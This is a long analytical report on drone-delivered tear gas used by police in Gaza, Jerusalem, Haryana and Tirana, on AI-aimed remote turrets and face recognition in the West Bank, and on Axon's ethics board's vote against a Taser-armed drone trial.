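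The army's rules of engagement help explain why. According to the UN investigators, the rules let snipers shoot "key inciters" in the legs for conduct such as burning tyres, cutting the fence or leading the crowd. Israeli forces shot 4,903 people in the lower limbs, many of them unarmed and hundreds of metres from the snipers. Gas can replace bullets only if commanders forbid shooting in situations where gas would be enough. The rules allowed shooting in many situations that police elsewhere would handle with gas.

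Pushing the crowd back did not reliably protect people either. A sniper shot a man who was smoking alone more than 400 metres from the fence, and doctors had to amputate his leg. Sniper fire also killed Fadi Abu Salmi, who had already lost both legs, as he sat in his wheelchair under a tree at least 250 metres from the fence.

The investigators concluded that lethal force was rarely necessary or proportionate. In the United Nations' *The UN Independent Commission of Inquiry on the 2018 Gaza protests* (2019), their chair, Santiago Canton, said that some of the violations might amount to war crimes or crimes against humanity. Israel's acting foreign minister, Israel Katz, rejected the findings as "hostile, mendacious and biased" and invoked Israel's right to defend itself, according to NewsDay's *Gaza protest deaths* (2019). The investigators accepted that 29 of the people killed belonged to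 armed groups, but held that soldiers may not shoot unarmed demonstrators solely for belonging to such groups.

Crowley warned in 2015 that remotely delivered gas could act as a "force multiplier" and make firearms deadlier, as tear gas had in Vietnam. The evidence from Gaza shows that Israel used tear-gas drones and snipers at the same protests, but it does not show that the gas drove people into the line of fire.

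### From Gaza to Jerusalem

Israeli police first used the drones against the country's own citizens in January 2022, according to INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights. Thousands of people had gathered in the Negev, a desert region in the south, to protest against the dispossession of Bedouin communities. Police dispersed them with sponge bullets, stun grenades and tear gas from drones. The two organisations see this as part of a pattern, because Israeli police had already adopted sponge bullets and a foul-smelling spray called skunk water after the military used them on Palestinians in the occupied territories.

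On 22 April 2022, a Friday in Ramadan, Israeli police used a tear-gas drone at the Al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem, which Jews call the Temple Mount. Some 150,000 people had attended the midday prayers. Afterwards a small group carrying Hamas flags tried to break into an empty police post, and the drone's gas sent crowds running across the esplanade, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Israeli police storm Jerusalem holy site after rocks were thrown*. The Times of Israel's *Lapid* (2022) describes a larger disturbance, in which several hundred people threw rocks and scuffled with officers.

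On either account, the police faced a disturbance, but the gas also reached people who had no part in it. A reporter for VICE World News saw women and children caught in the gas when a drone dropped several canisters. The outlet said this was the first time drones had dropped gas on crowds at Al-Aqsa, and that Israel had by then authorised the drones for wider use in the West Bank and Jerusalem.

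There is little public record of later use. On 5 April 2024, during dawn prayers on the last Friday of Ramadan, police dropped gas from a drone on worshippers at Al-Aqsa, according to the news agency Wafa, as relayed by IMEMC. About 65,000 people were there. Both outlets are Palestinian, and their account does not cover what led the police to act.

Tear gas remained common in the West Bank in 2026, but not every report of its use mentions drones. Alais and Altawell (2026), in *Israeli forces injure Palestinian farmer during raids on olive farms*, describe people firing tear gas and stun grenades at farmers near Beita in October and do not mention a drone. This single incident does not show whether police were still flying drones elsewhere.

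### What distance changes

Keeping officers out of danger is a good reason to use a drone. On the day of the Al-Aqsa flight, a rock hit a policewoman in the face. An officer out of range of stones is safer and has less reason to panic and shoot. This argument is weaker for Gaza, where a fence, berms and a wide strip of open ground already protected soldiers well by separating them from most of the crowd. Only four Israeli soldiers were injured at the protests in nine months, though the drones may have contributed to that.

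The Israeli drones carry cameras, and their operators may see better from above than an officer in a gas mask looking through smoke, so critics sometimes overstate how little an operator can see. But a camera helps only if the operator looks carefully and is willing to hold back. In Khan Younis, the operator either missed the hospital's markings or saw them and released the gas anyway.

Police could also warn crowds before a drone releases anything. The maker of the South African drone advertised loudspeakers for talking to the crowd, and officers on the ground can make announcements. A rule requiring police to give an audible warning and time to leave would place little burden on them.

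Gas dropped from a drone is harder to escape than gas fired from the ground. Police who fire gas from one end of a street usually leave the other end open, and people can see which way to run. A drone can release gas in the middle of a crowd or behind it. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights argue that this confuses people instead of dispersing them in an orderly way, and the scenes at Al-Aqsa support their argument. The danger was greater there than on Gaza's open fields because walls and gates limit the ways out of the compound. The two organisations also call the weapon inherently inaccurate, whereas ISPRA promises "maximum accuracy". Neither side has published test results that would settle the matter.

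Some objections are about dignity. In 2014 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote that using unmanned weapons on striking miners "could easily be viewed as less than human treatment". That reaction is a weak basis for a ban, though many people would share it, because being gassed by a police officer in person is also undignified.

The strongest objection concerns the advantage that Shabtai praised, the drones' ability to reach new places. When police had to throw or fire tear gas from where they stood, people well behind the front of a protest were usually out of range. Distance gave crude protection to many of the people who had done nothing to justify force, including medics, families and the elderly. Drones remove that protection, so police who use them need a rule about whom they may gas.

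## Police tear-gas drones in India and Albania

Police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on marching farmers in February 2024. Albanian police appear to have begun using the same method in the autumn of 2026. Haryana's police used the drones openly, with equipment available in India, while Albania's police have explained very little about their use. Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets police use tear gas, so any limits on these drones have to come from national law and human-rights law.

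### Indian purchases before 2024

In April 2015, police in Lucknow, the capital of Uttar Pradesh, announced that they had bought small drones to release pepper over violent crowds. The city's police chief, Yashasvi Yadav, said that tests had gone well. No well-documented use on a crowd followed.

The central government later developed its own equipment. The Border Security Force, which guards India's frontiers, runs a plant at Tekanpur in Madhya Pradesh that makes tear-gas munitions for police across the country. In 2022 it presented a device for dropping them from a drone. State police could therefore seek this equipment from a government factory, and foreign export controls would not have stopped them.

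### The farmers at Shambhu

On 13 February 2024 thousands of farmers from Punjab set out for Delhi to demand a law guaranteeing minimum prices for their crops. The government of Haryana, which lies between Punjab and Delhi, had blocked the roads with concrete, barbed wire and spikes, restricted gatherings and cut mobile internet in several districts. In an earlier protest, farmers had camped on the edges of Delhi for a year and forced the national government to repeal three farm laws, and the authorities did not want another such protest.

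At Shambhu, where the main highway crosses into Haryana, some farmers tried to pull the barriers away. Haryana police fired tear gas from the ground and dropped more from drones. Police said that protesters had thrown stones and that officers had used the gas to restore order. They counted 24 injured officers at Shambhu and a second crossing on the first day. Farm leaders said about 60 protesters were injured. Both counts came from parties to the clash, and neither shows how many people the drones hurt. The next day, some farmers flew kites to try to tangle the drones' rotors.

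The police had a reasonable case for using some force at the barricade, since people were attacking it and officers were getting hurt. It is harder to justify gas that fell well behind the barricade, on people waiting on the road.

The most serious reported injuries did not come from drones. Punjab's health minister, Balbir Singh, said three farmers had lost their eyesight after the police action. On 21 February a young farmer, Subhkaran Singh, died of a head wound at Khanauri, another crossing. The post-mortem found metal pellets, and the two sides disputed who had fired them. As in Gaza, the drones flew during a confrontation in which people also suffered much worse harm than tear gas causes.

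Haryana police used the drones again at Shambhu that day. In December 2024 they fired tear gas at groups of about a hundred farmers who tried to walk to Delhi, but the tear gas alone does not show that drones were flying. The protest camps lasted until March 2025, when Punjab's police cleared them.

### Gas across a state boundary

Punjab's government, run by a party opposed to the one governing Haryana, objected to Haryana's drones crossing into Punjab. The senior civil servant in Patiala, the Punjab district next to Shambhu, wrote to their counterpart in Ambala, Haryana, asking that the flights into Punjab stop. Haryana's home minister, Anil Vij, rejected the complaint, arguing that police could hardly be expected to stop at the boundary when people attacked them and then ran back across it.

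Punjab has the stronger case under Indian law. Under the constitution, policing and public order are matters for the states, and one state's police may exercise their powers in another only if that state's government consents. The criminal procedure code then in force let officers pursue a suspect anywhere in India, but only to arrest that person, so it did not cover dropping gas on a crowd.

Section 129 of the code also allowed a magistrate or a police officer of sufficient rank to order an unlawful assembly to disperse. Police could use force if people disobeyed, or if their conduct already showed they were determined to stay. Farmers dragging away a barrier probably met the second condition. The case for using force against people standing quietly in Punjab was much weaker, because Haryana's restrictions on gatherings did not apply there.

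In *Anita Thakur v. State of Jammu and Kashmir* (2016), India's Supreme Court accepted that police may use force on a violent crowd but held that continuing to use it after the crowd is under control violates the protesters' rights. Using a tear-gas drone over the rear of a march raises the same issue, because people there may be peaceful while others elsewhere in the crowd are fighting.

These rules govern how police use force. Section 129 did not require a state to test a new weapon, consult doctors or ask its legislature before buying one. India's general drone rules, issued in 2021, exempt the armed forces but not the police. They deal mainly with registration, airspace and safety, including the carriage of dangerous goods, so a police force could comply with all of them and still use tear gas on the wrong people.

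The farmers' protest led to several court cases. On 13 February the Punjab and Haryana High Court told the authorities to use force only as a last resort. In March it ordered an inquiry, led by a retired judge, into Subhkaran Singh's death. In July it told Haryana to reopen the highway, but the Supreme Court took up that dispute and appointed a committee to talk to the farmers. None of these orders decided whether the drones were legal.

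### Tirana, 28 November 2026

Albania's protests began in late May 2026 over a luxury resort linked to an investment firm founded by Jared Kushner, the US president's son-in-law. Students joined in September with complaints about education and living standards, and the demands grew to include the resignation of the prime minister, Edi Rama. On 28 November, Albania's independence day, thousands of people gathered in the capital, Tirana.

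The march began peacefully, according to *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Small groups of masked demonstrators then broke away and smashed the windows of ministry buildings. Police used tear gas and water cannon against people throwing rocks and Molotov cocktails. The report, last updated at 4.47 p.m. local time, does not mention drones.

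Other outlets had already reported them. At 3.54 p.m. the Sarajevo daily Oslobođenje published *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026), which described social-media footage of water cannon and of drones with tear gas, and attributed to the same posts the claim that police were dropping gas directly over the crowd. *Dronët me gaz lotsjellës* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, reported that by about 4 p.m. protesters had withdrawn to Skanderbeg Square, the city's main square, while a police vehicle kept spraying water. The site accused the police in its headline of copying Israeli methods in Gaza. The protesters were still in the square at 5 p.m., and 24 Orë's *Tymi mbulon sheshin “Skënderbej”, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët* (2026) reported that police were dropping gas towards them from drones.

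If the crowd had withdrawn, the police needed a new reason to gas it, and they may have had one. 24 Orë's *Protestuesit zhvendosen drejt Bashkisë së Tiranës, policia ndërhyn me gaz lotsjellës* (2026) reports that protesters regrouped in the square and then moved to the city hall, where a group struck the windows with sticks. Police could argue that they were breaking up a crowd that was about to attack again. Judging that argument would require knowing when each drop occurred and what the people underneath were doing.

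24 Orë is not a neutral source. The headline of its *Shikoni pamjet* (2026), which put the number of police on duty at nearly 2,000, describes Tirana as under the heel of Rama's "police state". Several outlets may also have relied on the same few videos. The Ukrainian agency UNN wrote more cautiously that security forces had "probably" used drones to drop gas grenades.

The closest thing to official confirmation came before the protest. On 9 November, Erald Kapri, an opposition member of parliament, told a committee that drones had dropped tear-gas canisters at earlier demonstrations. Skënder Hita, the head of the State Police, replied that the force uses special equipment, including water cannon and drones, under laws and government decisions, according to JavaNews.al's *Kemi policë me kafkë të çarë e këmbë të thyer!* (2026). Hita acknowledged using drones but did not explicitly confirm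 that they dropped gas. Together with the footage, his reply makes it very likely that police dropped gas from drones on 28 November, but it is not a police account of that day.

### The injured and the warning

UNN reported 61 people hurt but did not say in its summary who had counted them. The figure seems to be a total for the protest, which would include people hurt by stones, batons, water cannon and gas fired from the ground. *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026), from OBCT, an Italian research centre on the Balkans, covers the whole weekend, including a second demonstration for Liberation Day on 29 November. It reports dozens of injuries, attacks on journalists and one protester in hospital in critical condition. These figures do not show that a drone injured anyone, though canisters dropped on a dense crowd could easily have done so.

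Official injury figures for October explain why the police wanted more distance from the crowd. The interior minister, Ervin Demo, said that two weeks of protests had injured 347 people: 200 police officers, 107 protesters and 39 bystanders, including journalists. Those numbers add up to 346, but Hita gave 201 injured officers, which accounts for the difference. Albanian Daily News' *347 Injured in Two Weeks of Violent Protests in Tirana* (2026) reports both counts. They come from officials with an interest in showing how violent the protesters were, and the police can count their own injured more easily than demonstrators who avoid hospitals. Even so, the protests put officers in real danger.

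Demo said the authorities had to guarantee the right to protest and a proportionate police response. Seven officers had been suspended and were under investigation, and an internal oversight body was examining dozens of other cases. Hita said the police had identified 52 people suspected of violence. Tirana Times' *Albanian Government Tightens Protest Laws as Crisis Deepens* (2026) reported on 26 October that the government had also announced legal and financial penalties against protesters. By late November the police faced allegations of violence and arbitrary detention during the October protests, according to Tirana Times' *In The Shadow of the Police Uniform* (2026).

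The police used the drones on 28 November without warning people first, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?*, published that evening. People in a noisy crowd can miss an announcement, so the report does not prove that nobody made one. The police could answer the claim fairly easily by publishing the time and wording of any order to disperse, and a recording if they have one.

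### The device on the ground

The same Gazeta Shqip article has a photograph of equipment from a drone that came down during the protest and had reportedly been dropping tear gas. A circuit board carries the name "SPECRYS – Crystal Grating Technology". The newspaper linked this name to an Israeli company, citing the case study on Gaza by INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights. According to the newspaper, the case study identifies Specrys as a maker of systems for releasing tear gas from drones.

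This is a useful lead but falls well short of proving a sale, because a label that shows who made a component doesn't show who bought the finished system, when, or whether the seller knew where it would go. The photograph also needs a documented chain of custody to tie the board to a police aircraft, since the board could have come from one of the many other drones in Tirana. Gazeta Shqip's *Dronë, pajisje përgjimi dhe 75 llastiqe gjuetie për protestuesit* reports that police searching a warehouse in October found 239 drones without paperwork. Officers had arrested the 23-year-old who held the warehouse, on suspicion of selling protesters slingshots and metal balls to use against police. Nothing suggests that those drones carried gas.

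Officials could clear this up by publishing the purchase records. Kapri had asked for them at the 9 November hearing on the 2027 police budget. The police had recently acquired the drones and four water-cannon trucks, and Kapri doubted they could have held a tender in so few days. If someone had donated the equipment, Kapri wanted to know who.

Press reports differ on what Hita answered. JavaNews.al quotes Hita as saying that the new vehicles had cost the state budget nothing ("0 lekë"), and that the equipment had been "taken into use" and had not been donated by partner police forces. Top Channel's *Nga erdhën 4 autobotet e rinj dhe dronët që u përdorën* (2026) also has "taken into use" in its headline. But in *Pajisjet e reja për shpërndarjen e protestuesve* (2026), the news site Albeu.com reports that Hita said a partner country had donated the equipment.

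Both accounts could be partly right, since a foreign government might donate equipment that no foreign police force had owned. "Taken into use" could also mean a loan. The remark about zero cost concerned vehicles, so it does not establish what the drones cost. A parliament should know which of these is true before it approves the next year's police budget.

Nearly three weeks later, Gazeta Shqip was still asking when the police had acquired the technology, how much of it, under what contract and at what price. It also asked which protocol authorises officers to drop gas on a crowd that includes peaceful protesters, journalists and passers-by. By 30 November the opposition Freedom Party had asked parliament to set up an inquiry into police conduct, according to a headline on 24 Orë.

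### What Albanian law required

Hita's reference to "laws and decisions of the Council of Ministers" suggests that the police have a general power to use special equipment. That power does not determine who may order a drone to drop tear gas, what warning officers must give first or how far the gas may spread beyond violent people.

Those details matter under Albania's constitution, which does not allow limits on rights to go further than the European Convention on Human Rights permits. In *Abdullah Yaşa and Others v. Turkey* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a 13-year-old boy struck in the face by a tear-gas canister. It found that firing canisters directly at people on a flat trajectory was not appropriate policing, and it criticised Turkey for having no specific rules on their use at demonstrations. In *Ataykaya v. Turkey* (2014), which concerned a man killed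 by a canister, it again called for clearer rules.

Both cases involved launchers, and the judges regarded high-angle shots as generally acceptable. The court objected to the risk of a canister hitting someone and to the lack of rules for controlling that risk. Both objections can apply to a canister dropped on a packed square, though the police could argue that a drone drop is more like a high-angle shot than a flat one. If Albania has no written rules for drone drops, it would have trouble defending them in Strasbourg even if the drones hit nobody.

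Albania co-sponsored the 2021 OPCW decision against spraying incapacitating chemicals in policing. This does not help the protesters, because the decision covers only chemicals that act on the central nervous system, not tear gas. Albania could therefore support the decision and still use tear gas on a crowd from the air without contradicting itself.

### Whether Tirana was the first in Europe

The title of Genc Burimi's piece on the protest, *Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë* (2026), calls Albania the first country in Europe to break the taboo on tear-gas drones. The claim is false if it includes military use, since drones had already dropped tear gas on soldiers in Ukraine.

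If limited to police use against protesters, the claim may well be right. But a single earlier case would disprove it, and a small tear-gas drop at a minor protest or in a prison might have attracted little attention abroad. "The first widely reported police use on a European protest" would be a safer description.

The date of first use is also doubtful. In an article about the late-November protests, *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation*, Sula (2026) wrote that police had used the drones for the first time. But Kapri had described canisters falling from drones almost three weeks before 28 November. Unless Kapri was mistaken, Albanian police had already dropped tear gas from drones at one or more earlier protests, and the independence-day march was the one that attracted foreign attention.

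### How far the practice has spread

Security forces dropped tear gas on crowds from helicopters long before they used drones. In May 1969 a National Guard helicopter released tear gas over protesters at the University of California, Berkeley. British forces dropped CS gas from helicopters on rioting prisoners at Long Kesh in Northern Ireland in 1974. UN human-rights investigators reported in 2025 that Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion, a police unit, had dropped tear gas on crowds from helicopters during the 2024 uprising.

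Helicopters need a crew, fuel and somewhere to land, so dropping tear gas from the air was mostly limited to armies and well-equipped national forces. Small drones make it practical for city police departments, and Lucknow's was already buying them in 2015. Israel, India and Albania are the best-documented cases of police dropping gas from drones. The practice spread slowly, to three countries in eight years, even though companies had long been advertising the equipment. Other police forces may have doubted that it worked, feared the publicity or seen no need for it.

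India and Albania, the two newer adopters, also show that police need little in place before they can use tear-gas drones. India had a domestic manufacturer, an old law on dispersing crowds and courts willing to hear protest cases, yet police in Haryana were able to fly the drones before any court had ruled on them. Albania had much less industry of its own but still acquired the drones, and its parliament learned of them after they had reportedly flown over the crowds.

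## AI-aimed guns in the occupied West Bank

By the autumn of 2022, the Israeli army was testing remotely operated guns over a checkpoint in the city of Hebron and on a guard tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp, both in the occupied West Bank. The guns can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Their software uses AI to keep them aimed at a target, whereas the police drones in Gaza, India and Albania depend on their operators to aim.

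### Two sites and a changing list of ammunition

The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported on the Hebron gun on 24 September 2022, in an article that the French academic group AURDIP republished as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. The army had mounted the gun above a roadblock on Shuhada Street, where soldiers and Palestinian demonstrators had often clashed, and called the installation a pilot project. Israel National News reported that soldiers controlled the gun from off-site.

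*Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), an Associated Press (AP) report published in the Los Angeles Times that November, covers both places. At Al-Aroub, a crowded hillside camp in the southern West Bank, two turrets stood on a tower covered with surveillance cameras. Soldiers inside a guard tower fired them by pressing a button. They may have been quite close to the people they were shooting at, but they were behind cover.

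The army's account of the ammunition changed. Haaretz first reported that the Hebron system could fire all three kinds of ammunition, and the army then clarified that it would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot. By November the army was telling AP that the system fired crowd-control weapons such as sponge-tipped bullets and tear gas, and people in Al-Aroub were describing a lot of gas. These statements may all have been true of different sites at different times. The army had also changed its account of an earlier remote-controlled weapon in Bethlehem, which sprayed foul-smelling skunk water from the top of the separation wall. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army installs new, remote-controlled weapon atop separation wall* reports that the army said this weapon could also fire tear gas, then told the Israeli rights group B'Tselem that it could not.

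### What the maker says its software does

Smart Shooter, an Israeli company that also has a contract with the US Army, built the guns. Its chief executive, Michal Mor, told AP that a person has to choose both the target and the ammunition. According to Mor, quoted in *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets* (Min, 2022), a soldier looks through the system's sight, locks on to someone and presses the trigger, and the software makes sure the round goes only to that target. Pressing the trigger is therefore more like giving permission to fire, and the software determines the timing of the shot.

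If Mor's description is accurate, the turret is AI-aimed but not autonomous, because a soldier still decides whether to shoot and whom.

Some accounts claim more autonomy for the guns than the evidence supports. Min calls them "autonomous" in the same article that quotes Mor on the trigger. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs an incident database in which the entry *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022) describes a machine gun that "autonomously tracks and fires at targets". The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. Neither Haaretz nor AP reported that the gun fires without a soldier's decision.

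Mor also claimed that the weapon cannot hit bystanders. This is a bold claim even for sponge-tipped bullets, since people in a crowd move, and it makes little sense for tear gas, because even a perfectly aimed canister gasses everyone near where it lands. The software also can't verify that the soldier chose the right person. Mor spoke of a "legitimate target" and gave the example of a terrorist among civilians, but soldiers using the gun for crowd control will mostly face stone-throwers, onlookers and people trying to get home.

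Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER* (2024), a brochure for a light remote-controlled weapon station, lists automatic scanning and target detection as features and advertises "increased lethality". But the news site ForkLog pointed out that the Hebron turret did not appear on the company's website, so it may differ from the products in the company's brochures. If the turret does detect targets automatically, a soldier might choose among people whom the software had already marked, and a busy operator could easily start accepting the software's suggestions.

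### The army's case

The army says the turrets keep soldiers out of danger and make them easier to supervise. It also says that better aim lets soldiers hit "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid bystanders. Soldiers at Al-Aroub faced stones and firebombs. In the West Bank as a whole, 2022 was the deadliest year since 2006, and the violence had killed more than 130 Palestinians by mid-November. Palestinian attacks inside Israel had killed 19 people in the spring, and AP counted at least 10 Israelis killed in recent attacks.

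This argument is a serious one for sponge-tipped bullets. Haaretz noted several cases in which they badly injured people, and B'Tselem's spokeswoman, Dror Sadot, told AP that they can kill. The harm depends heavily on where the bullet lands, so a gun that reliably hits a leg would be safer than a frightened soldier with a launcher. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and have no emotions. The benefit still depends on soldiers choosing to aim at the leg. Neither the army nor the company gave AP injury figures that would show whether they did.

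The argument about accuracy does much less for tear gas, which is what residents of Al-Aroub mainly complained about.

The army also promised that the turrets would not fire live ammunition, telling Haaretz that its trial of remote-controlled crowd dispersal "does not include remote control of live gunfire". This was a statement of policy, and the army did not claim that the equipment would make live fire impossible. Israel already had a system in Gaza for firing live rounds remotely, according to Haaretz, and ForkLog found two automated devices on Smart Shooter's website that could carry an assault rifle. Scharre thought such systems would eventually use deadly force unless countries agreed on norms. The army could change its policy without moving the towers or retraining most of the operators, and people in the camp might not learn of the change until someone was shot.

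### What residents described

Residents of Al-Aroub told AP that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," said Hussein al Muzyeen, a shopkeeper. Unlike demonstrators, who can try to walk out of the gas, families at home have to shut themselves in and hope it stays outside.

Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, said that the gun was faster than the soldiers and that its tear gas could reach the far end of the camp. He also told reporters that a soldier "presses a button or something and it fires by itself". This fits Mor's account quite well, although it sounds like a claim that the gun is autonomous. From the street, a gun that turns to follow someone and fires a moment after an unseen soldier presses a button would seem to act alone.

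The same student described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the gun fired gas up and down the hill. If this account is accurate, the turret supported raids that put soldiers in the streets, which weakens the claim that it kept them away from violence. It may still have protected the soldiers who would otherwise have fired the gas.

Residents said the gun fired without warning. The army told reporters that it regulates the turrets like its other weapons, but it did not mention warnings in the published statement. Some residents could have missed a warning in the noise. The turrets have cameras, so the army may have footage of what happened before each shot.

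The evidence from Al-Aroub shows that the army used the turrets to fire tear gas there, but not how often or how many people the turrets hurt. Min's article used AP material, and both reports rely heavily on Abu Hishesh, so neither independently confirms the other.

There is even less evidence about Hebron. Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* cites videos of the device above the checkpoint, but neither Haaretz nor AP described it ever firing. Objections there were mostly about what might happen. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in the city, said hundreds of people passed the gun and a malfunction could affect many of them. AP reported that Amro and other residents also worried about hackers.

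Amro also complained that the army was using Palestinians to test products for Israeli companies. ZNetwork's *Israel Using Palestinians as Lab Rats With AI Powered Gun at Checkpoint* reports critics' view that Israel does this so it can sell weapons abroad as "field-tested". The army described the Hebron gun as a pilot, so residents were right to call it a test, and people who needed to use the checkpoint could hardly opt out. The motive is harder to prove, because an army with a real crowd-control problem would also want to try new equipment before buying more.

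### Face recognition on the same street

The Hebron turret stood on one of the most closely watched streets in the West Bank. Since 1997 Israel has fully controlled the part of the city called H2, where about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a face-recognition system called Red Wolf at Checkpoint 56 on Shuhada Street. Researchers counted at least 24 cameras on the outside of the checkpoint. Haaretz did not give the number of the checkpoint below the turret. It was probably Checkpoint 56, but the published descriptions do not prove it.

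According to soldiers' testimony, Red Wolf photographs each person who enters the checkpoint and compares the face with its records. A soldier's screen then shows whether to let the person through, turn them back or detain them. If the system doesn't recognise a face, a soldier can match it to an identity card so that the software recognises the person next time. One soldier said their battalion held a competition to add the most new names. Amnesty found that only Palestinians had to use these checkpoints and that the databases contained only Palestinians.

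The evidence for Red Wolf is stronger than that for the turrets. An Israeli commander who served in Hebron described the system to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, and two other members of the military independently supported the account. Residents said soldiers had identified them before they showed any papers. The army had not officially confirmed that it used face recognition. In reply to Amnesty's report, it said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

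Amnesty considers the system part of Israel's apartheid against Palestinians. NGO Monitor, a pro-Israel group that criticises human-rights organisations, calls the report a smear in *Amnesty's War on Israel Joins Its War on Technology*. The group says the report leaves out terrorism and the ways technology can make security less intrusive. The last point has some support. The commander thought that Red Wolf made crossing quicker for people it recognised, at least in theory. Another soldier testified that, at a road junction elsewhere in the West Bank, soldiers pointed their weapons at Palestinians because they had no device with them for checking identities.

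But the time saved depends on the database being right. Eyad, who lives in H2, told Amnesty that soldiers could stop people on their way home by saying that their names were not in it. Software also leaves soldiers less room to be lenient. Two activists said that soldiers at the checkpoint used to be bored and sometimes lenient, which had helped people get through.

### Whether the two systems are connected

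No public evidence shows that the turret uses face recognition or receives names from Red Wolf. A Haaretz article and Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) both mention the two technologies without claiming a link between them. Amnesty's description of Red Wolf includes cameras, databases and turnstiles but no weapon.

The two systems also do different jobs. Red Wolf identifies people as they stand in a turnstile facing a camera, while the turret tracks a person whom a soldier has picked out, which does not require the person's name. The best hint that the two could be connected is in Smart Shooter's 2024 brochure, which says that the company's weapon station can receive targets over existing military networks. The brochure does not show that the Hebron gun could do this, or that anyone ever sent it facial data.

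Identification can lead to force even when the system that identifies people isn't connected to a weapon, because a soldier can act on the result. Amnesty reports that in June 2022, about three months before Haaretz reported the turret, a soldier in Hebron was talking to visiting activists and then scanned their guide's face with a phone. The soldier reportedly detained the guide, put him in plastic handcuffs, took him to an abandoned house and threatened to kill him. Amnesty's *Surveillance stifles activism* identifies the guide as Amro. This is Amro's own account, and he is also the main critic of the turret in the press, so much of what outsiders know about Hebron comes from one person. Still, the account describes a plausible way for a database to lead to violence, because the soldier's behaviour changed after the scan.

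Having both systems at one checkpoint would also affect protest. Someone who joins a demonstration on Shuhada Street risks being hit by a sponge-tipped bullet that day and may have to show their face to the same army on the way to work the next morning. Residents can't avoid Checkpoint 56 because they need it to reach shops, schools and doctors. Activists told Amnesty that soldiers recognised them and kept them out of the area, which supports the point about surveillance. There is no comparable evidence on whether the gun kept anyone at home.

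### The turrets since 2023

In June 2023 Human Rights Watch wrote that Israel had recently installed Smart Shooter turrets "in Hebron and Bethlehem". Al-Aroub lies between the two cities, and a photograph of its turrets illustrated the article, so "Bethlehem" may refer to the camp and not to a third site. No later dated report seems to describe the guns in use, so their status in 2025 and 2026 is unknown. The army may have removed them, or reporters may have stopped writing about them because they had become ordinary. The army had declined to tell AP whether it planned to install more.

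Restrictions on Palestinian movement continued. A United Nations survey in early 2025 counted 849 checkpoints, gates and other obstacles in the West Bank, including H2, according to OCHA's *West Bank Movement and Access Update* (2025). In September 2026 the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reported in a headline that Israel was using an AI system called Yanai to follow Palestinians' movements in the West Bank moment by moment. The headline did not mention weapons.

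Smart Shooter was still selling remote-controlled weapon stations in May 2026. The brochure for a newer model, *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026), advertises that several stations can be controlled together and can share targets in real time. There is no evidence that this model is in the West Bank. If an army put one soldier in charge of several such guns, that soldier might still press the trigger for every shot, but would have less time to look at each person first.

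## Taser drones and armed police robots in the United States

In June 2022 Axon, the company that makes the Taser, announced plans for drones that would fire stun guns at school shooters. Nine of the 12 members of its ethics board resigned, and the company paused the project within days. Axon has not abandoned the idea, though it is not publicly known to have sold an armed drone. A smaller company is installing drones with pepper spray in American high schools.

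The drones in Gaza, Haryana and Tirana released gas on crowds, whereas these American proposals are for using drones against a single armed attacker. That use is much easier to defend, so the argument is largely about whether armed drones would be limited to it.

### The ethics board's vote

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had wanted armed drones for years. In a 2019 book, he imagined one stopping a shooting at a daycare centre, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Defense One's *The Inventor of the Taser and the Body Cam Wants to Put* (2021) reported that by October 2021 he was also pitching them for use in war.

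That year Axon asked its AI Ethics Board, an outside panel of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, to assess a Taser that could be mounted on drones and robots. Nine former members later described the deliberations, with New York University's Policing Project, in *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). The paper reports that several members thought some uses, including crowd control at protests, did not deserve further consideration. The board assessed only the use it found most persuasive, in which a Taser on a drone might let officers avoid shooting an armed person. An ordinary Taser works at short range, so officers who cannot safely approach such a person often use a gun.

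The board spent more than a year on the question. It first designed a trial with the strictest safeguards it could think of:

- A person would decide on every shot, with no standing orders such as "fire at anyone holding a gun".
- The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was within the rules.
- Officers would be at the scene, and elected representatives would have approved the programme.
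- The police would investigate each use and publish the result.
- Axon would be able to disable the weapon if a police force misused it.

The board then voted eight to four against holding the trial, even with every safeguard in place. The majority's main objection was to the state of American policing. The country has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality. Many enforce their own rules poorly, and courts often shield officers from lawsuits. Axon could vet a police department but not everyone the department hired. In an average year, almost 1,100 officers working in Florida had previously been fired by another agency.

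This objection also applies to the handheld Taser, which about 94% of American police agencies already issue. It is still a good reason to be more cautious about a new weapon than an old one, because a company can hold back a product far more easily than it can recover one from thousands of police departments. The four members in the minority thought the chance to reduce police killings, which numbered more than a thousand a year, justified a trial in a few cities.

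### The announcement and the resignations

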